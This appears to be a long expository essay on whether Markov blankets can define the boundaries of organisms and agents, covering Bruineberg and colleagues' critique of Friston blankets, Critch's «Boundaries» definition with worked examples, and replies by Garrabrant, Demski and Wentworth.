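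Bruineberg and colleagues mention an exception that deserves more weight than they give it. Scientists also use Bayesian networks to work out how a system's parts influence each other, by changing one part and observing the rest, and they rarely penalize complexity when they do. A doctor who finds that the reflex survives an injury higher up the spinal cord has learned something about the patient, and the result would have been the same whatever model she chose.

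### The map and the mountain

Bruineberg and colleagues think that many writers on active inference have mistaken a feature of a map for a feature of the land. Mountains and rivers on a map stand for things in the world, while contour lines are aids for the reader. They call a Markov blanket in the original sense a Pearl blanket. It belongs to a network, which is a map, and identifies which variables matter for estimating another. A Friston blanket, a name Martin Biehl suggested, is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings.

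They found single papers that shift from describing a boundary as a Markov blanket to treating the blanket as the boundary itself. Micah Allen and Friston wrote in 2018 that the boundary of a system "can be described as a Markov blanket", which anybody could accept, but on the next page they wrote that a system's existence depends on "conserving its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". Other papers describe the blanket as "inducing" the independence between inside and outside. To a statistician this is backwards, because the independence is what makes a set of variables a blanket, and something else, such as a membrane, produces the independence.

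Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues are the most explicit that boundaries do not depend on the observer. They wrote in 2019 that their claims about boundaries are ontological, or about what exists, and that "we are letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". Bruineberg and colleagues contrast this with a later passage from the same paper, about "placing our Markov blanket around *Homo sapiens*". If researchers can place a blanket around a cell, a person or a species as they please, the systems do not determine their own boundaries.

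Bruineberg and colleagues see three positions that a proponent of blankets could take. A literalist holds that the world simply is a network of networks, with blankets inside blankets. They call this a "blanket-oriented ontology" and grant that it might be interesting, but it would have to be the starting assumption of a metaphysical project, not a result. A realist holds that blankets represent real boundaries without being identical to them. The realist then has to explain why one way of turning the world into random variables is better than all the others, and with that explanation may no longer need the blanket. An instrumentalist holds only that blankets are useful for modelling the world. This is a safe position, but it means that blankets cannot settle where a mind or an organism really ends.

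Some realists add that a blanket marks the edge of a living or thinking thing only if the system it surrounds minimises free energy, or minimises it most. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this condition excludes very little, the same problem that arose with the pendulums and stones, and that it is circular, because one needs to know which states are sensory and which are active before one can say that a system minimises free energy.

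Bruineberg and colleagues also ask whether the spinal neurons infer the doctor's intentions from the hammer, which they think would make the neurons a very unusual kind of agent. Proponents have since become more willing to accept such results. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) claims that any physical thing looks as if it infers the properties of its surroundings, which presumably applies to both the neurons and the hammer.

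This leads to a dilemma. Pearl blankets are uncontroversial and useful in statistics, but they have not so far produced any interesting philosophical conclusion about life or minds. Friston blankets would produce such conclusions, but anyone using them has to state and defend extra premises that connect the mathematics to the world. Bruineberg and colleagues suspect that the conclusions would rest mostly on those premises. They accept that this is not a problem for someone who is an instrumentalist about all of science, but they doubt that many of the people making claims about Friston blankets are.

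They also recommend that researchers keep two projects separate. In "inference with a model", an organism uses a model of its surroundings, and scientists try to work out which one, for instance by recording brain activity and eye movements while people look at things. Blankets may appear in the calculations without anyone having to believe that they exist in the world. The soup simulation belongs to "inference within a model", in which a scientist simulates a whole world and asks when one part of it comes to infer the state of another. Only this second project requires blankets to be boundaries.

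### What the commentators said

Micah Allen, a neuroscientist who had co-written the sentence about conserving a boundary, sided with Bruineberg and colleagues in his commentary. He complained that researchers often change the parameters of an existing Markov model and present it as a new model of emotion or of how people sense their own bodies, without ever fitting it to data. He listed some of his own papers among the examples.

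Miguel Aguilera and Christopher Buckley, who had worked on the earlier critique of linear systems, thought that Bruineberg and colleagues' article had conceded too much by tacitly accepting that one can identify a blanket from a system's wiring. Aguilera and Buckley's results on missing links count against this, because even a cell that touches the world only through its membrane will in general have no exact Markov blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues had argued that a blanket need not correspond to a physical boundary, and Aguilera and Buckley added the converse. They expected the problem to be worse in nonlinear systems than in the linear ones they had studied, but they did not claim that living things never have blankets.

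The best reply on behalf of blankets comes from a commentator who argued that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to become an instrumentalist. This argument has considerable merit. A liver cell and the person it belongs to both keep themselves going, and a theory that identified only one of them would be incomplete. Similarly, a town's border is no evidence against the border of the country around it. Scientists in every field add assumptions to their mathematics before they apply it, and people don't usually conclude that the objects they study are unreal.

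But the number of blankets is only part of the problem. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that one could divide a cell into five arbitrary parts and, with suitable thresholds, find relations of conditional independence for a part too. A theory can allow several boundaries as long as it includes the cell, the organ and the person and excludes the fifth of a cell. Blankets alone don't exclude it, so a defender of many boundaries has to say what does.

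Another commentary treats the blankets as part of the agent's own model of the world. An agent that plans must distinguish what it caused from what would have happened anyway, and plain conditional probability does not do this. Using the invented numbers from above, if the patient's model has a variable for the neurons firing but none for the decision to kick, the chance that the hammer struck, given that the neurons fired, is 79%. A patient who reasoned only this way would conclude that kicking on purpose makes it likelier that the doctor has tapped. To get the right answer, 50%, the patient has to treat the kick as set from outside the model and cut the arrows that normally lead into it. Rats also seem to treat a light differently when they have switched it on themselves than when it comes on as a signal for food.

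On this view, the blankets that matter for thinking are features of an agent's own model of itself and the world, and the question of where its physical edge lies is left to the modeller. The doctor's tap is an action to the doctor and an event in the world to the patient. This makes the boundary relative to an observer, but the observer is the agent itself, which has a practical reason for drawing the line where it does. The line could still be wrong. Someone whose leg moves because of a shove, and who thinks that he moved it, has made a mistake, and to call it a mistake we need some fact about where he ends that his own model does not supply. (Treating one's own action as coming from outside the modelled world is also very close to what the dualist models do.)

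In *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) grouped their replies around three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using them commits one to about reality, and what they can explain. They ended by criticising the indiscriminate use of Markov blankets and the free energy principle. The second question seems the most important, because a proponent who answers it clearly has chosen a side of the dilemma.

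### Relative to a model, or arbitrary?

The comparison with contour lines suggests a less bleak answer than the one Bruineberg and colleagues draw from it. Contour lines are not physical features of the land, but they are not arbitrary. Once surveyors choose a zero level and an interval, the land determines where the 500-metre line runs, so two surveyors who make the same choices will draw the same line. Similarly, once someone has fixed the variables, their probabilities, the inside and the amount of leakage to allow, those choices determine which variables form a blanket.

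Different choices need not contradict each other either. In the network without the nerve signal, the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer screen off the cortical command from every other variable. This remains true of those variables after we add the nerve signal, so the coarse model is still correct about everything it includes. But the old blanket does not screen off the command from the signal itself. If we know that the hammer struck and the neurons fired, the chance of a cortical command is 27%. It falls to 25% if the nerve signal came, and rises to 100% if it did not. Blurred measurements are different, because the blanket no longer holds when the nerve signal is recorded as yes or no. Even then, the two records agree about the patient and differ only in how much one instrument reveals.

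A boundary would be arbitrary if nothing favoured one set of choices over another. Bruineberg and colleagues show that the definition of a Markov blanket does not favour any, but they do not show that nothing else could. One might score all the possible insides, favouring those that leak little for their size, or that last a long time while their contents change. A whole cell would probably score better than a fifth of one, because a cut through the middle of a cell crosses much more traffic than the membrane does. People would still disagree about how to score the insides, but they would have a definite criterion to argue about.

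Some of the objections also depend on starting from a statistical model of limited data. A definition could instead start from the complete physical state of the doctor's office, including every particle in it, and the laws that determine how that state changes. Nobody will ever have such a description, but a definition can still refer to it. Not knowing where a boundary lies would then be ordinary ignorance, like not knowing where a fault runs under a city.

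In this setting the co-parents mostly stop being a problem. Physical influences pass between neighbours, so over a short enough time only things at or next to the skin can affect it. The blanket includes the thin layer of air around the leg, and the hammer while it touches the knee, but not the doctor across the room. A definition based only on what a thing's next state depends on involves parents and no co-parents.

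The objection that this confuses the map with the territory is also much weaker here, since the particles are the territory. It still applies to some extent, because conditional independence requires probabilities, and the laws of motion don't determine how likely each starting state is. Critch's measure of leakage depends on these probabilities too.

The nearest cause of the kick also depends on how often we describe the office. If we describe it once a second, the whole reflex fits between one description and the next, and the hammer directly causes the kick. If we describe it a thousand times a second, the hammer acts on the skin, the skin on the tendon, and so on up the nerve. A definition that uses the full physical state must therefore either name a time step or give results that don't change much when the step gets shorter. It must also say how to divide the state into parts, and particles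 are only one way to do it.

The complaint about the inside still fully applies, because even someone who knew the position and velocity of every particle in the office would have to say which particles make up the patient, or supply a rule that picks them out.

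## Critch's definition of a living system

Critch's definition starts from the complete physical state of the world, which avoids much of the trouble with the seven-variable reflex. It still has to say which part of that state is the patient. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Critch defines a living system, or organism, by four conditions:

- (a) It is part of the world.
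- (b) One part of it, the boundary, approximately separates another part, the viscera, from the rest of the world. The separation is causal.
- (c) The state of the boundary splits into active features, which direct influence outwards, and passive features, which direct it inwards.
- (d) The boundary and the viscera together make decisions that perpetuate all four conditions.

Critch intends condition (d) to include itself among the things to perpetuate. He expects such systems to be common, because systems whose decisions keep them going will tend to outlast others. He avoids the word "agent" because many living things are not very agentic.

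### The world as a chain of states

Let W be the set of all possible states of the world, where each state is complete in every detail. A transition function T gives the probability of each state at the next time step, given the current state. If we also specify the probability of each starting state, applying T repeatedly gives a probability distribution, which Critch calls φ, over complete histories of the world.

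Write W_t for the state at time t. Each state depends only on the one before it, so the past and the future are independent given the present:

W_{<t} ⫫ W_{>t} | W_t

where ⫫ means "is independent of". This is the Markov chain from snakes and ladders, with the state of the universe in place of the token's square. Critch knows that he is leaving out relativity and quantum mechanics, and he doesn't think that this makes the idea of a boundary useless.

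He then splits the state of the world into the viscera V, the boundary B and the environment E, and splits the boundary into an active part A and a passive part P:

W ≅ V × B × E and B ≅ A × P, so W ≅ V × A × P × E

The sign ≅ stands for a bijection, which means that every state of the world corresponds to exactly one combination of states of the four parts, and every combination corresponds to exactly one state of the world. The four parts therefore cover the whole world without overlapping. For a person, V might be the brain and organs, P the surfaces of the eyes and ears, A the hands and voice, and E everything else.

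Each part is a function of the whole state of the world. It need not be a region of space or stay in one place, which will matter for things that move.

### Four missing arrows

There are sixteen possible direct influences among the four parts from each time step to the next, counting those of a part on itself. In Critch's definition, the boundary works if four of these are absent.

| Influence of | on V | on A | on P | on E |
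|---|---|---|---|---|
| V (viscera) | allowed | allowed | absent | absent |
| A (active boundary) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| P (passive boundary) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| E (environment) | absent | absent | allowed | allowed |

Influence from the environment has to reach the passive boundary first, and influence from the viscera has to reach the active boundary first. After that, the influence may go anywhere. For example, an eye is part of the passive boundary, but it may still warm the air in front of it.

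No real boundary blocks these influences completely, so Critch measures how much gets through. He uses conditional mutual information:

Infil(φ) = Agg_t I( (V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t )

Exfil(φ) = Agg_t I( (P_{t+1}, E_{t+1}) ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t )

The first formula measures infiltration. Suppose someone knows the present state of a person's viscera and of both parts of her boundary, and wants to predict her viscera and active boundary one step later. Infiltration is the number of bits by which also knowing the present state of the environment would improve the prediction. It is zero if she is well sealed, because everything about to affect her insides has already reached her senses. Exfiltration is the number of bits by which knowing the present state of her viscera would improve a prediction of her passive boundary and the environment one step later, for someone who already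 knows the present state of everything else.

Agg combines the values from all time steps into one number. Critch allows an average, a discounted average or a maximum, and the choice can make a large difference. For example, a bullet wound barely changes a person's average infiltration over eighty years, but it may determine the maximum.

Critch says there is a perfect information boundary when both measures are zero. He calls the boundary in the usual case an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because it has distinguishable inward and outward channels.

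Critch's formulas compare one instant with the next, whereas Friston's later definition compares the inside and the outside at the same instant. Critch can therefore accept the one-way chain that caused trouble for the free energy principle. The internal variable's next state depends only on its current state and the blanket's, so with a short enough time step the infiltration is practically zero. A thermometer can therefore have a boundary under Critch's definition. His formulas also leave out co-parents, which made the doctor's hammer count as a sense organ.

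### A machine with four bits

A tiny world shows what the formulas count. It consists of a machine and a coin. The machine has a memory (V), a lamp (A) and a sensor (P), each of which is either 0 or 1. The environment (E) is a fair coin that someone tosses afresh at every step. At each step the sensor copies the coin, the lamp copies the memory, and the memory copies the sensor:

P_{t+1} = E_t, A_{t+1} = V_t, V_{t+1} = P_t

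The machine has one fault. With probability ε, the memory skips the sensor and copies the coin directly, so V_{t+1} = E_t.

To find the infiltration, take an observer who knows the memory, lamp and sensor, and ask how much the coin would help her predict the next memory and lamp. It doesn't help with the lamp, which will copy the memory she already knows. The next memory differs from the present sensor only if the fault occurs and the coin disagrees with the sensor, which has probability ε/2. Her uncertainty is therefore h(ε/2) bits, where

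h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about an event of probability x.

Now let her see the coin. Half the time it agrees with the sensor, and she knows what the memory will be whether the fault occurs or not. The other half of the time the memory follows the coin with probability ε, which leaves h(ε) bits of uncertainty. On average she has h(ε)/2 bits left, so

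Infil = h(ε/2) − h(ε)/2

This is the same at every step, so it doesn't matter whether we take the average or the maximum.

| Probability of the fault, ε | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 |

For small ε, the infiltration is about ε/2. At ε = 1, the memory always copies the coin, and the machine's interior is fully open to its environment.

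The exfiltration is zero for every ε, because the sensor's next state is the present face of the coin, which an observer outside the memory already knows, and the next toss is independent of the memory. The exfiltration is positive if ε is 0 but the sensor has a different fault, copying the memory instead of the coin with probability δ. The memory's contents then reach the passive boundary without going through the lamp, and the exfiltration is h(δ/2) − h(δ)/2.

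Unlike plain conditional independence, the formulas also distinguish perception from action. If the faultless machine's sensor is mislabeled as active and its lamp as passive, the coin appears to act directly on the active boundary, which gives 1 bit of infiltration, and the memory appears to act directly on the passive boundary, which gives 1 bit of exfiltration. With the correct labels, both are zero.

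### What the bits depend on

The infiltration depends on the coin's bias as well as on the machine. When ε is 1, the memory always copies the coin, and a fair coin gives an infiltration of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time gives 0.08 bits, and a two-headed coin gives zero, although the machine is the same in all three cases.

This happens because mutual information measures how much things vary together under φ, and something that never varies provides no information. An unlocked door counts as sealed if nobody ever comes through it. At the extreme, a world with deterministic laws and a single possible starting state has no infiltration or exfiltration under any split, because every later state is already certain.

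The laws of motion don't determine the probabilities of the starting states, so a defender who says that φ is the true distribution for our world, and not the observer's choice, still has to explain what makes it the correct one. One could also measure the hole by intervention, setting the coin by hand and checking whether the memory changes. That would fit the word "causally" in condition (b), but someone would have to decide which interventions to consider.

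The length of the time step is a bigger problem. Critch writes that future work could add a parameter for the resolution of time but that he doesn't think this is crucial, though it is in the coin machine. The faultless version has no infiltration when we observe it at every step. If we observe it only at every second step, the sensor copies the coin and the memory copies the sensor between observations, so V_{t+2} = E_t. Someone who knows only the machine's present state can't predict V_{t+2}, but someone who also sees the coin can. The infiltration is now 1 bit, the same as for the machine with no working sensor.

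The same would happen to the patient in the doctor's office if we described the office only once a second. The time step has to be shorter than the time an influence takes to cross the boundary, and that time differs between a bacterium and a country. Critch's definition doesn't currently include a rule for choosing the step, though it could.

### Decisions that keep a description true

Condition (d) requires an account of what it means for a system to decide. The true probabilities of what the viscera and active boundary do next may depend on all four parts of the world:

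T_t: V × A × P × E → Δ(V × A)

Here Δ means the set of probability distributions over whatever is in the brackets. A decision rule may use only what belongs to the system:

r: V × A × P → Δ(V × A)

A decision rule describes the system as if the environment could affect it only through its boundary. One of Critch's examples is to update beliefs by Bayes' theorem and pick an action with nearly the highest expected utility. Another is to accept any option that is good enough. He says the definition allows any rule of the right type.

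Every decision rule is probably slightly wrong, because some influence always bypasses the boundary. Critch measures how wrong with a description error, which must be zero exactly when r agrees with T_t for every combination of states. One candidate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with r when the true probabilities are T_t. Another is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

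Zero description error implies zero infiltration. If r agrees exactly with T_t, the true probabilities of the next viscera and action don't depend on the environment, since r doesn't take it as an input. Someone who knows V_t, A_t and P_t therefore learns nothing more about the next viscera and action from E_t, so the infiltration is zero.

The reverse does not hold for every rule, because a sealed system can have a bad description. But with the Kullback–Leibler error, averaged over the states that actually occur, one can say exactly how the two are related:

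description error of r = infiltration + divergence of r from the best possible rule

In the coin machine with ε = 0.1, the best rule that doesn't use the coin predicts that the memory will match the sensor with probability 0.95. Its error is 0.052 bits, the same as the infiltration. A rule that gives a match probability 0.9 has an error of 0.076 bits, and the extra 0.024 bits come from using the wrong probability.

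Critch stresses that the error measures how well the decision rule predicts what the system does, so a system that decides badly can still have a low error. For example, if a man walks steadily towards a cliff, a rule that predicts he will keep walking has a low error until he reaches the edge.

The rule has to stay accurate over time. Critch combines the errors over an interval from time σ up to time τ into an aggregate:

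ADE_{σ,τ}(r) = Agg′ DErr(T_t, r), for σ ≤ t < τ

Agg′ is again something like an average or a maximum. If the aggregate is small, r fits the interval well, so infiltration stayed low throughout and nothing the system did badly damaged the accuracy of its own rule.

To see how a system could damage it, suppose the coin machine has a shutter as part of its active boundary. The memory copies the sensor when the shutter is closed and the coin when it is open. A rule on which the machine always keeps the shutter closed has zero error forever. Suppose instead that the machine follows a rule on which it opens the shutter at the first step and leaves it open. The first step matches the rule exactly, but from then on the coin determines the memory and even the best rule is off by 1 bit per step, so the average error over a hundred steps is 0.99 bits. The machine makes this rule false by following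 it. This is the circularity in condition (d), which requires the system to follow a rule that continues to describe the system when the system follows it.

A matching rule for the surroundings, the situation rule, predicts the next passive boundary and environment from the active boundary, the passive boundary and the environment, without using the viscera. It works perfectly only if exfiltration is zero, and, like its counterpart, it can remain accurate or break down. Critch suggests that an environment is hospitable if it keeps its situation rule valid, and that this could define a living system's niche. An organism survives if neither rule makes the other break down.

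The formal version of (d) is looser than the words "making decisions" suggest, and it doesn't exclude rocks. We can label a rock's outermost layer of atoms passive, the layer beneath it active and the rest viscera. If the time step is short enough, atoms affect only their neighbours, so the environment doesn't directly affect the active layer, the viscera don't directly affect the passive one, and all four forbidden influences are absent. The equations for heat and vibration in the rock give a function from V × A × P to probabilities over V × A, which is all Critch requires of a decision rule. That function will stay accurate for a very long time.

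The shutter suggests that the definition could be repaired by requiring that some alternative behaviour was physically available to the system and would have destroyed its boundary. The machine would meet this requirement because the same parts would have failed under a different rule, whereas the rock has no shutter to open. Stating the requirement precisely would take some work, since one would have to specify which alternatives count as available.

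### Three objections to free energy

Critch recognises how close his definition is to active inference. He found Friston's writings somewhat inscrutable about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, so he built his own version from Judea Pearl's causal diagrams. After his second draft he came across a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, which divides the world into four parts in nearly the same way. He disagrees with the textbook's assumption that living systems minimise free energy, for three reasons.

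Critch says many organisms are satisficers, which look for something good enough and then stop. Organisms can also bargain collectively to save energy and spend it on other goals, however idiosyncratic, and Critch thinks anyone who presumes energy minimisation will miss this. Critch also holds that real organisms are more likely to exist because they tend to preserve their functioning as decision-makers than because they minimise surprise to their models of the world.

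The point about saving energy seems the weakest, because free energy in active inference is measured in units of information, and an animal could reduce it while burning a lot of food. Friston's side also has a reply about satisficers. They claim that a persisting system behaves as if it made its usual states likely, and an animal that wanders among many good-enough states also has a set of usual states.

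Friston and Critch disagree more fundamentally about why organisms exist. Unlike Friston's surprise, Critch's description error does not depend on a steady state. A growing child has no steady state, but she can have a decision rule that takes her present size as an input and predicts that she will be larger next year. Critch's definition can therefore cover growth and ageing.

### Garrabrant's objections

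Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the embedded agency series, replied enthusiastically in the comments. He had been thinking of a boundary as screening off the inside from the outside symmetrically, and the post persuaded him that ignoring direction had been an important mistake. But he wanted several changes to the model.

He first objected to dividing the boundary into an active and a passive part. He proposed that the active part should be the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the perceptive part the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. The two parts together cover the boundary but may overlap.

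Critch answered that his wording already allowed for mixed cases, since the active boundary is only *primarily* controlled by the viscera. He thought that if one could break the boundary into a very large number of fine-grained features, one could sort them by Shapley value so that the two parts would cover everything without overlapping. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the credit for a joint result. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds when it joins those already present, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could join.

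Critch does not say what unit he would use for control, but bits are a natural choice. Suppose the viscera and the environment are two fair coins, and a boundary feature copies the viscera three-quarters of the time and the environment the rest. The viscera alone provide 0.456 bits about the feature, the environment alone 0.046, and both together 0.594. The viscera add 0.456 bits if counted first and 0.549 if counted second, so their Shapley value is about 0.50. The environment's is about 0.09, so the feature goes into the active boundary.

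Garrabrant accepted that he had been responding to an older draft, but he still found it especially unrealistic to split the boundary neatly into A × P. He thought some features would seem to be under the control of both sides or of neither. For example, suppose a feature is 1 when the viscera and the environment differ and 0 when they match. Neither one alone gives any information about the feature, but together they determine it, and each gets a Shapley value of half a bit. A tie-breaking rule could assign the feature to one side, but the choice would be arbitrary. Such features may be common in a grip or a handshake.

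Garrabrant also objected to treating the parts as physical nodes. He wanted viscera and environments to be features of the world instead of sets of things in it. He developed this idea in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), which distinguishes two ways of dividing up a world. One can sort its objects into those inside and those outside, or factor its possible states into independent features. Every sorting of objects gives a factoring of states, but not every factoring comes from a sorting.

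The coin machine shows how much larger the second set of options is. If its four parts are fixed objects, there are only 24 ways to assign them the roles V, A, P and E, one each. But there are about 1.3 trillion ways to factor the world's 16 possible states into four labelled features with two values each. One such feature might be "the sensor matches the lamp", which isn't located in either the sensor or the lamp.

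Garrabrant wants this freedom because he expects informational organisms to become more important relative to physical ones. His examples are genes, memes and algorithms, as well as a physical organism whose environment is predicting it. None of these has a boundary that one could find by sorting atoms into inside and outside.

The objection applies more to Critch's pictures, which show regions of space, than to his definition. The four parts are functions of the state of the world, and Critch says they needn't correspond to physically distinct regions. He told Garrabrant that he wanted his concept to cover social boundaries, for which particles are usually a poor starting point. He proposed the terms "boundary part" for a piece of space and "boundary factor" for a feature of the state, and Garrabrant agreed completely. Garrabrant still has a deeper worry, because he now doubts there is one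 true set of underlying features from which one could build all the others.

Critch and Garrabrant also differ on where the boundary belongs. Critch treats viscera, boundary and environment as three separate factors, and every combination of their states is a possible world. Garrabrant treats the boundary as the overlap between the agent and its environment, so it belongs to both. An analogy is a sheet of paper with a line drawn down it and a continuous pattern of colour all over. The left and right sides both include the line, so their colours must match there. Once those colours are fixed, any left side that fits them can go with any right side that fits them. The boundary still screens off the two sides from each other, in terms of both what is possible and what is probable.

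The objection about time is the vaguest. Garrabrant dislikes models in which an agent persists along a single line of time that exists before it does. He thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about screening off, so he expects a better theory of one to change the other. For example, he suggests that the history of an agent's development might be part of its boundary, since that history helps separate the agent from its environment. He admits that this isn't workable advice, and says it is better to use a simple notion of time to say something interesting about boundaries than to say nothing. The machine that changes from sealed to wide open when we look at it half as often suggests that he was right to worry about time, though not necessarily for his reasons.

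### The missing parts

Critch's definition can be used to score a proposed boundary but not to find one. Someone has to propose the split into V, A, P and E, as Friston had to propose eight particles for the inside of his soup. Searching for the split with the least leakage isn't enough, because a split that puts the entire world into the environment and gives the other three parts one possible state each has no infiltration or exfiltration, yet describes no organism. A search would also need to reward something else, such as how much the viscera contain or how much passes through the proper channels. Critch also sets no limit on acceptable leakage, which is reasonable for a general definition but leaves the user to pick one.

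The definition also has no coarse-grained variables. V, A, P and E together describe the world down to the last particle. No organism could store such a description of itself, and no scientist could measure it. Critch mentions that a later post might define compressed versions of the four, which could fit inside the mind of the organism or of someone watching it. When Garrabrant questioned the split between active and passive, Critch likewise postponed the question of whether A would look like actions in the ordinary sense. Until someone defines the compressed versions, we don't know whether a system with low leakage in full detail still has low leakage in the terms people use to describe it, because coarse-graining can destroy a blanket, as the nerve signal in the knee-jerk reflex showed.

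Critch conjectures that when many different living systems share a world, they tend to develop standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries. He argues that anyone can express a boundary in terms of mutual information and causation, without knowing what the organism wants. He labels this section of the post speculation and adds, "I think there's a theorem here," but the post neither states the theorem precisely nor proves it.

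Critch appears not to have published any of these pieces by October 2026. His index page for the *«Boundaries» Sequence* left room for further posts, depending on the conversation that followed. Part 3b, published in December 2022, applies the idea to AI. In a short restatement, Critch (2023) describes boundaries as the approximate causal separation of regions in a physical space or an abstract one such as cyberspace. This description covers more than living systems and includes no formulas.

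Others have mostly simplified the definition. Chris Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) explains it with three parallel chains, for a human, a boundary and an environment, and omits the split between active and passive. This makes the idea much easier to follow, but the definition can no longer distinguish perception from action, since a machine with its sensor and lamp swapped would get the same score. Lakin adds that people work to reduce their own leakage, for instance by avoiding viruses, and suggests that an AI might locate human boundaries by causal discovery, which means inferring from data what causes what. *An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents* (2026) divides the world into the agent, the external world and the dynamics that mediate between them, and uses this division to define goals as events that the agent's model of herself treats as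 likely but that happen only if she acts.

The most direct attempt to supply a search procedure is Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), a program that looks for agents in unlabelled data. It cites the «Boundaries» sequence but uses a condition closer to Friston's: given the present inside and the present boundary, the next inside and the next outside must be independent, up to a small number of bits. This condition and Critch's can disagree. In the coin machine with ε = 1, where the memory copies the coin every time and ignores the sensor, Critch's formula gives 1 bit of infiltration. By Zarncke's condition the machine has no leak, because the next memory depends on the last toss, the next outside is a new toss, and the two tosses are independent.

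## A grasshopper and a glider: boundaries that move

A Markov blanket, as most people use the term, is a set of nodes in a network, and those nodes don't move. Sam Eisenstat, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, noticed that this makes it hard to use a Markov blanket as the boundary of an agent that moves in response to what it perceives. Abram Demski published Eisenstat's argument on the forum LessWrong in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) and concluded that attempts to represent an agent's boundary with a Markov blanket were doomed. He withdrew that conclusion after John Wentworth, another LessWrong author, replied, but he still thinks the argument shows a drawback of the approach.

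### A hop along a row of cells

Eisenstat's argument applies to models in which each node gives the state of one small region at one moment, as a physics model might. Chris Lakin summarised the argument in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* with the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses.

Suppose a grasshopper is in cell 3 of a row of five cells. Each cell can be empty or contain a hungry or fed grasshopper. A shadow falls from the left or the right with equal probability, and the grasshopper hops one cell away from it. No fixed set of cells will contain the grasshopper and nothing else at the next moment, whichever way it hops. Cell 2 alone will contain the grasshopper half the time and be empty otherwise. Cells 2 and 4 together will always contain it, but one of them will be empty. If we choose neither,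 we lose the grasshopper.

More hops make this worse. Suppose the row is long and a new shadow falls before each hop. After ten hops the grasshopper could be in any of eleven cells. Counting every moment from the start, it might occupy any of 66 nodes, and it actually occupies eleven. The smallest set sure to contain the whole grasshopper is therefore five-sixths air. For an insect that sat still, or walked right at a steady speed, the set would contain no air.

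Those 66 nodes still have a blanket that screens them off, as any set of nodes does. But the blanket surrounds everywhere the grasshopper might go, so a beetle that wanders into cell 4 while the grasshopper is in cell 2 counts as part of the inside.

Waiting to see where the grasshopper lands doesn't help. Blankets are defined by the probabilities in a model, and Demski points out that learning the values of some variables doesn't change which sets of nodes are blankets. If we instead updated the model on complete information about the world, every set would be a blanket, because when every variable is already known, none can change the probability of another.

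Updating on the grasshopper's path alone destroys the evidence that the grasshopper perceives anything. Once we know that it hopped right, cell 4 contains all of it and no air, and we still have something to learn, such as whether it is hungry. But the shadow determines the hop, so if we know the hop, we already know the shadow, and the shadow gives us zero further bits about what the grasshopper's eye registered.

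Martin Biehl had met the same obstacle six years earlier, in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017). He compared possible histories of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same simple rule, and observed that a moving pattern can occupy different cells in different histories. A set of random variables has the same members in every history, and only their values change. So such a pattern can't be a set of random variables, though Biehl allowed that treating it as one may be justified in particular cases.

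Demski mentioned a workaround in his original post, which is to build the model so that a single node represents the agent at each moment, wherever it is. He thought this made the blanket pointless, because anyone who has such a node has already found the agent.

### Skin temperature, wherever the skin is

Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. Demski had been thinking of sets of nodes that cut a graph in two, which Wentworth called structural blankets. The general definition only requires a random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent once we know its value. A random variable can be any function of the state of the world, however complicated.

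Demski accepted this, and gave skin temperature and the light falling on the skin as examples. One can calculate both from a complete physical description of the world, but not by a simple rule, because the skin keeps moving.

The grasshopper shows how well this works. It has an eye, a brain and legs, each with a value of left or right. At every step the eye copies the direction of the shadow, the brain copies the eye, the legs copy the brain, and the grasshopper moves one cell in the direction given by the legs. This is the faultless coin machine from the discussion of Critch's definition, with legs in place of a lamp. The viscera are the state of the brain, wherever the brain is. The active boundary is the state of the legs and the passive boundary is the state of the eye, also wherever they are. Everything else, including the grasshopper's position, belongs to the environment.

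Infiltration and exfiltration are then both zero. The next state of the brain and legs depends only on the present eye and brain. The next eye, position and shadow don't depend directly on the brain at all. So the boundary is perfect and it travels with the grasshopper. (The position has to go somewhere, since Critch's four parts must cover the whole world, and it seems reasonable to count where an animal is as a fact about its surroundings.)

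Demski's post was mainly aimed at Critch, but Eisenstat's argument as it stands doesn't apply to Critch's definition, because *«Boundaries», Part 3a* makes the boundary a function of the whole state of the world. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that such a function could even include a list of ones and zeros marking which cells the boundary currently occupies. Another commenter answered that this would probably amount to Wentworth's more general blanket.

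### Finding the skin in the first place

Wentworth expected Demski to resist, so he supplied the counter-argument himself. We presumably can't know which function of the variables is the agent's blanket without already knowing where the agent will be. Wentworth still thinks that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but he concluded that the simplest version of the idea lacks a piece that deals with "where the agent is".

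Demski found this confusing. Someone can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

He is right about location, but I think Wentworth's worry still applies in another form. In a row that contains only one grasshopper, the rule "read the cell that isn't empty" always finds it, and the rule's author needn't know where the grasshopper is. If we add a beetle, a stone and a second grasshopper, the rule has to distinguish grasshoppers from other things, so its author has to know what a grasshopper is, and blankets were supposed to supply that knowledge.

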